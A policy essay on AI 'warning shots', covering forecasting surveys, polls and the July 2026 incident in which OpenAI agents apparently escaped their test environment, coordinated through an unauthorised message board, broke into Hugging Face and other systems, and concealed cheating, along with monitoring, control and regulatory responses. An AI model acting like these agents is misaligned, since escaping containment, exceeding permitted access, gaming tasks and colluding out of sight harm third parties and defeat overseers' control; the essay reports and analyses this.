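A single event can also be evidence about both claims. One concerned participant thought that if testers found that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, an adequate policy response would become more likely, but dangerous AI would also be closer. The participant couldn't tell which effect was larger. Another would have cut their estimate from 60% to 3%, mainly because they thought a system willing to demonstrate such abilities would probably be aligned. A single number for the risk after a warning doesn't show this reasoning. The rise from 22% to 32% after a disaster suggests that most of the concerned group would see the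 disaster as bad news on balance, but it doesn't show how much they expected governments to do about it.

These forecasts were also unstable. The organisers asked twice about two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk after such a sequence was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, lower than if the disasters never happened, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics first gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt at least four of the twelve policies, then a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five, which is harder. At most eleven people in each group answered, so a few changes of mind can move a median a long way.

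People were not good at predicting their own changes of mind either. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six cited growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public, including one who went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Attention is the lowest level of response, so people can take it as a sign that stronger measures are coming long before any are adopted.

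The study's organisers sorted participants by their estimates of risk and not by the policies they wanted, so the groups don't match the two sides of the debate about a halt. People with different estimates can want the same policy. One sceptic argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

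### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

One question was whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to involve errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

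This is the nearest thing in either study to a recent forecast of a warning shot, but it measures harm, not evidence of a larger danger. A fatal explosion caused by a badly designed AI controller would count, even if people learned nothing from it about loss of control. The July break-in killed nobody and did far less than $100 billion of damage, so it would not count. The 62% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the probability that the arrival claim is true.

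The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected a restriction later because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

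Together, the two forecasts suggest that experts don't think governments need a disaster before they will act. The median forecasts imply roughly a 15% chance (a quarter of 62%) of a major harm event by 2031. Even if every such event led to a restriction, that would account for less than a third of the 50%. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people, and smaller warnings could account for some of the rest. The result weakens the symmetry objection, which assumes that governments rarely act without a warning, but only for a mild measure, since delaying one model's release doesn't limit what companies may develop.

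On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this as a yes to the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

Some forecasters wrote that they doubted AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Optimists and pessimists agreed, however, that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The difference does not reflect timing alone, because the rapid scenario also has far more capable AI.

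### A pair of questions that would separate the claims

Neither study included a question about the probability of an adequate response given a warning, so the answers can't show which claim leads to a disagreement. Two more questions would provide this information.

1. Before 2031, and before any AI catastrophe, will an AI agent break into another organisation's systems without its developer's permission and cause at least $100 million of damage?
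2. If so, within a year of the public learning of it, will the US government (a) open a formal inquiry, (b) put into force a new binding rule for frontier developers, or (c) limit the training of new models under an agreement with China that lets each country check on the other?

The first question describes the event without mentioning anyone's reaction, which avoids the circularity that Gwern complained about. Forecasters should give a separate probability for each part of the second, because people differ on what is adequate. They should also estimate how likely each measure would be in a year without such an event. If a binding rule has a 40% chance after a warning and a 35% chance without one, the warning adds only five percentage points.

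If a pause advocate and an incrementalist both answered the two questions and said which part of the second they would accept as adequate, they could quickly find out where they disagreed. The disagreement could be about what will happen, how governments will respond, or what response is adequate. They would still need to discuss whether a year was soon enough.

### Public opinion before and after July 2026

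Many Americans were uneasy about AI well before the July incident. In polling from the first half of 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it was too slow. But when the firm asked 6,594 people in March how they felt about AI's future development, 44% said they were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Evidently many people want AI to advance more slowly without being pessimistic about it. The question about pace didn't mention the possible downsides of slowing down or whether China would slow down too, so it is weak evidence of support for a halt.

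Opinion on regulating AI was also less partisan than opinion on regulation generally. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online poll of 2,257 likely voters from November 2025. Asked to choose between two worries about regulating AI, voters split 68% to 21%, with clear majorities of both Democrats and Republicans on the same side. Asked to choose between two worries about government regulation of business, they split 45% to 44%, and the parties took opposite sides. However, Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and it first asked whether voters trusted technology companies "to adequately prioritize safety", which may well have made them readier to want rules for those companies. Making people choose between two worries also hides how many have no strong view.

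*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is better evidence of political pressure than a poll about the pace of AI, because it concerns a vote people had just cast. But it is still their own account of why they voted, and people often give several reasons for one vote. Combining AI with data centres also makes the answer hard to interpret, because a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills counts the same as one who fears losing control of AI.

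These results don't show whether the July incident changed anyone's mind. The exit poll can't be compared with the earlier two because the three polls used different questions and sampled different groups. The simplest test would be to repeat Blue Rose's question about pace, word for word, with a similar sample.

Even a large rise in public concern would be evidence of pressure on institutions, but not of how they would respond. Legislators have to choose a measure, agree on its wording and pass it, while companies lobby them and other problems take up their time. Officials then have to enforce it. Public concern can help at each step, as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, but it doesn't determine which measure passes. If Congress limited the construction of data centres, it might satisfy many of the voters in the exit poll yet leave the most capable models as dangerous as before.

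High public concern is therefore a reason to raise the probability that a warning leads to an inquiry or a new law, since politicians who act can expect voters to approve. It is a much weaker reason to expect a verified international limit, because foreign governments, which American voters don't elect, would also have to agree.

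## What AI developers did after July 2026

AI companies can change how they train and test models without waiting for a law, so their conduct is the earliest evidence of how institutions respond to a warning about AI. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents left their permitted environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to anticipate this, and its account of the incident shows where it missed warning signs.

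### Eight weeks of warning signs

The trouble began in training, well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that needed a missing file on May 12 left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Agents on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate, but over the next few weeks such notes grew into a message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams saw both the messaging and the internet access.

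OpenAI had another chance to act on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a test of hacking skill and found that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They may have thought signs of hacking were normal during a hacking test.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline. Responders opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control. They revoked the agents' access, closed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know what the board meant, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

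Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own network prompted another investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files that AI agents had stored. When OpenAI reported the credentials on July 20, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on July 21. Agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

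OpenAI evidently found it harder to recognise the warning than to act on it. It took about eight weeks from the first sighting to recognise what was happening, and might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't announced the break-in. OpenAI then acted within days. It was stopping the tests by July 20 and had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible by July 25, although it didn't find and shut down one last version from the same family until July 29.

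OpenAI explains that agents' misbehaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. On July 5 the responders treated the agents much as they would have treated human intruders, by finding the way in and closing it. But the agents were OpenAI's own models, and they went back to the same tests and looked for another way out. An alignment specialist would probably have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating at all.

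OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made it. An alert also isn't enough by itself. On June 27, people who received one correctly described what the agents were doing and still let the test continue.

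### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models wherever they could run code in its research systems or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while OpenAI used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that these measures were narrower than the word "pause" implies.

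OpenAI had good reason to pause reinforcement learning in particular. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Tasks that may have been impossible made the problem worse. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task and stop.

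The incident was one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was that OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. On August 18 it said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met stricter security requirements, while some training and tests that already met them went ahead. Continuing that work honoured the pledge only if the new controls were good enough, and OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

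The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, can use tools. Simple detectors watch the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

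Under this rule, staff who are unsure need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. But the rule would have helped on June 27 only if staff had regarded the alert as real. If they can treat an alert as a false alarm because "this is just the hacking test," the same mistake could happen again.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work. This reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does, so it could eventually slow OpenAI's research more than going two weeks without reinforcement learning did.

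### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, so this part of its response reached the second level, inquiry. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

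The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, according to Redwood Research's web version, so it left out the sighting in late May and the discovery of July 19 and 20. The investigators focused on what the agents did and why, and much less on what managers did. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of the failures to recognize and escalate the problem.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents offer many small failures to learn from, provided that companies let investigators examine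 them.

### What has resumed since

On August 26 OpenAI said that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

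In September, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests, before that model had caused any public harm. This is better evidence of a changed policy than the two-week pause, because almost any company would stop and fix its security after an embarrassing break-in. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The delay was short, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so at least some Astra development had evidently gone ahead. OpenAI could have trained this model without the largest planned run, so the release doesn't show whether that run has started. The new version may be better aligned or only better at passing the tests, as Carlsmith's argument about strategic models implies.

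### Calls to slow down together

AI executives were asking for regulation before they knew about the break-in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on July 16 that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all published detailed proposals in the previous five weeks. So the break-in can't explain everything they did afterwards. But within two months the leaders of all three companies were also calling for slower progress.

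The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day. The signatories thought no company or country could slow things down alone, so they wanted an international effort to build the tools for pacing, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

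The employees' letter is better evidence of what the companies were willing to support than of pressure from their staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Astral Codex Ten gives most of the credit for the letter to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The letter belongs at the first level, attention, because it committed nobody to any action.

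On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because of the July incident. Amodei accepted that the incident had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but thought that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei also warned other companies against treating the incident as only OpenAI's problem. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had too.

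Amodei argued that a slowdown would be useful now, though it would not have been in 2023. The models of that time couldn't carry out long tasks or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so researchers would have learned little from them about how later models might go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's two-week pause provided between 2% and 4% of that time, and only at one company.

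The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

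Anthropic committed only to the first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November. Anthropic therefore carried out its promise in under three months, but evaluators inside a company can check a limit on its speed only if the company has set one.

The leaders of rival companies OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly backed the idea of a slowdown within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Agreeing carried little risk, because under the essay's proposal they would slow down only as part of a group. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The terms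 fell far short of a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### A proposed limit and how to measure it

On November 30, The Next Web reported a more specific proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They want AI companies to agree to a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

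A limit needs a measurement, and theirs came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and, before each one, assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* words)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely words. If it gives the right word a probability of one fifth, its perplexity is 5. Lower is better, so the proposed limit would be a floor. (Real models predict fragments of words, so companies would also have to agree on how to divide up the text.)

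Perplexity is practical for an agreement between rivals because it is a single number that any developer can calculate, and it has usually fallen as models have become more capable. It also doesn't require anyone to design new exams each time models master the old ones.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model can become much better at hacking or research by practising those tasks without becoming better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way.

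That last objection is especially serious after July. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication grew during reinforcement learning, so limiting only perplexity could encourage companies to do more of the training that contributed to the break-in. A better agreement would probably combine perplexity with tests of what models can do and limits on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, though it would be harder to negotiate and check.

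In his second essay, also from November, Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most capable models. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. So by December both leading companies had said they had delayed some training, and both wanted conditions on further progress that would also bind their rivals.

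### Competitors, investors and a lawsuit

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. This is consistent with what they had said, because Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast under pacing. But it makes the claim to be pacing very hard to check, because outsiders can't see how quickly a company would otherwise have moved. A company could release models at almost any rate and say that it had slowed down. If it announced a limit in advance, outsiders could check its conduct against that limit.

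The companies have strong reasons not to slow down alone. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears that the other would exploit its restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, which gave executives an idea of how investors view a slowdown. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Anthropic filed for its own on October 26.

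A slower race could also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially when Amodei called for restraint. An agreement that slowed every company equally might preserve that lead. That possible motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits.

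Competition law is another obstacle. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown can look like that to subscribers. The companies could reply that they were still competing, and the November releases would support that argument.

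The suit is a bigger obstacle to joint restraint than to a company acting alone. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause its own training or shelve its own model. But an agreement with Anthropic not to train models beyond a set capability would be much riskier in court, and both companies say they need that kind of agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results, but it would give them much less protection if they agreed to limit what they build.

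### Promises and completed changes

| What developers did | Level of response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Voluntary change | Complete |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run | Voluntary change | Still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI expanded monitoring and adopted the 30-minute rule | Voluntary change | In force; automatic shutdown was still in development in August |
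| METR and Redwood Research investigated | Inquiry | Complete, with a limited scope |
| Employees published "Pacing the Frontier" | Attention | Complete, but committed nobody to act |
| Anthropic admitted outside evaluators | Voluntary change | Under way by November |
| Six companies signed the White House accord | Voluntary change | Promise |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary change | Complete; a later version came out in November |
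| Anthropic delayed some training | Voluntary change | Disclosed in November |
| Amodei outlined a law | Binding rule, if passed | Proposal |
| Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits | Voluntary change, or a verified limit if governments enforced it | Proposal |

Developers have completed nothing beyond the third level, partly because companies can't pass laws. The third level is about as high as they can get without governments, so it is fairer to judge them by how much they did within it. They completed several measures that each could take alone, some of them costly. Every measure that would limit a company and its rivals together is still a proposal.

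Even OpenAI's own reforms were incomplete in August. Its technical report has a "Changes made" heading for each area of reform, but the text below often describes work in progress. OpenAI had restricted internet access and connected its monitors to a system that alerts staff day and night. It was still developing rules for which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report to senior people, and a tool for quickly stopping tests across the company. It had not yet settled who has the authority to stop a run or approve restarting it. Those decisions went wrong on June 27 and July 7, when staff who had seen part of the problem let the tests continue.

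## What governments did after July 2026

An agreement to slow every AI company at once would probably need government backing. In the five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the US Congress proposed many rules for frontier AI, including bills published in early December, but enacted none. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) retells a New York Times report from late November that found many proposals but no law.

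The table lists the main government acts of those months. Bills and proposals appear at the level they would reach if governments adopted them.

| Date (2026) | Act | Level of response | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | The White House says it is monitoring the incident | Attention | Complete |
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Binding rule | Not law |
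| August | The White House invites AI companies to review a safety framework | Voluntary change | Companies signed an accord in September |
| August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee call in Sam Altman | Inquiry | Briefing requested |
| September 9 | California enacts two laws on AI evaluators and auditors | Binding rule | Law |
| September 10 and 30 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI, then chairs a hearing | Inquiry | Hearing complete |
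| September | Florida seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards | Binding rule, for one company | Sought |
| September 29 | President Trump and six AI companies sign an accord | Voluntary change | First deadlines on December 31 |
| October 3 | The US plans to offer China a warning system for AI incidents | Attention | Plan |
| October 16 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Binding rule | Draft |
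| November 16 | The US Commerce Department issues a rule on AI chips | Binding rule | Issued |
| November 19 | 26 House members form an AI safety caucus | Attention | Complete |
| November 30 | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | Attention | Proposal |
| December 2 | The National Security Agency urges sensitive networks to replace old cryptography faster | None, because it doesn't constrain developers | Under way |
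| Early December | Members of Congress publish the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act | Binding rule; SAFE would also allow limits on development | Not law |

Only the California laws and the chip rule are both binding and final. The chip rule came out of a separate scandal about sales to China, and California legislators had introduced their two bills more than a year before the break-in.

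### Two bills in two days

On July 21, OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Two days later, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), and House members had introduced two bills.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’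 under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

This law would probably have made little difference in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and did so within days of understanding what they had done. But it had failed to recognise the early signs, which one of its teams had seen in late May. A federal official with the power to order a shutdown would have known even less. The power would be more useful against a company that recognised a danger and refused to stop.

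The FRONTIER Act would do more to address the lack of information. Its first version required risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors can hardly have written it in two days, so they must have had a proposal ready when the public started paying attention, as Kingdon's account of policy windows recommends.

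Congress had the FRONTIER Act ready but did not pass it. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models and pressed for a committee to work on the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and AI safety advocates. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

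### September's warnings and the leaders who rejected them

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Congress's August break explains some of the delay. But ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier and accused it and OpenAI of putting competition before safety. Amodei called for a slowdown two days after the senators acted.

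If insiders' warnings moved senators as much as the break-in did, whether institutions recognize a danger may depend on having credible people to explain the event. A company's employees would then be unusually important, because they can explain what an incident means before outsiders have the evidence.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that AI companies disclosed several more cases of models probing or breaking into outside systems. By late September, OpenAI's agents had accessed US and Australian government websites.

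US leaders still opposed new rules. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves but that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports these statements and describes Senate talks on a bill. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee. They had not released the text by mid-September. Thune wasn't sure the bill would win support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI proposal to be ready for a vote.

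Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. This is close to what pause advocates want, though a US law would not bind developers in other countries. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way for them to do it. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

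### A hearing that divided over China

The Senate hearing on September 30 is the best evidence of what happened after lawmakers recognised the warning. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's test helped compromise Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Altman declined an invitation to testify.

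None of the senators Liu quotes dismissed the danger, but they disagreed about whether the United States could act on it alone. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would keep going if America slowed down. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so tightly, would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy.

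Tan's race model is so pessimistic because it assumes that a rival is about to deploy no matter what happens. Gallego questioned that assumption, while Ernst accepted it. The disagreement did not follow party lines, so a change of majority might not settle it.

Hawley was more interested in liability, and argued that a company should pay for the damage its AI causes. The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for the worst harms. Such a penalty can slow the race in Tan's model, and a liability law would not require negotiating with China first.

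### An accord without enforcement

The day before the hearing, the White House reached a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also signed an executive order that day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in what the administration calls the era of super intelligence.

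The accord at first had no deadlines. On December 3, 65 days after the signing, the companies and the administration's Super Intelligence Force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
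- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But because the promises have dates, outsiders should know by February whether six companies did five specific things. The companies' general promises to slow down were harder to check.

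The administration also told companies to decide for themselves whether to slow development. When Axios asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Johnson had said much the same. But the companies mainly argued that none of them could slow down alone for long, and the September antitrust suit showed that slowing down together was legally risky. Neither side will slow development as long as officials leave the decision to companies and companies wait for officials to coordinate it.

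### Powers that governments already had

Developers still have duties under state law, even without a new federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour limit for reporting. Both laws set their harm thresholds too high to have required OpenAI to report the July break-in.

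California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. They regulate the people who check AI companies more than they regulate the companies. But they could make the White House accord more useful, because a promise to hire an auditor provides little assurance if anyone can claim to be an auditor.

Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards could be stronger than either. If it succeeds, one state could set a condition on development at a company with users worldwide. But it would bind only OpenAI, so competitors could keep training.

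The federal government had also shown in June that it could act quickly under existing law. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and got it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. When the government learned of this, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend everyone's access. The department lifted the controls later that month.

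This episode supports Trump's claim that the government already has a good deal of power over AI companies. But export controls, which can keep a model away from foreign users, were not designed to make a company investigate its test environment or change how it trains models.

### The new Congress

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January, every bill that the old one hasn't passed will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

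The Democrats still cannot pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump also still opposes federal AI legislation, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

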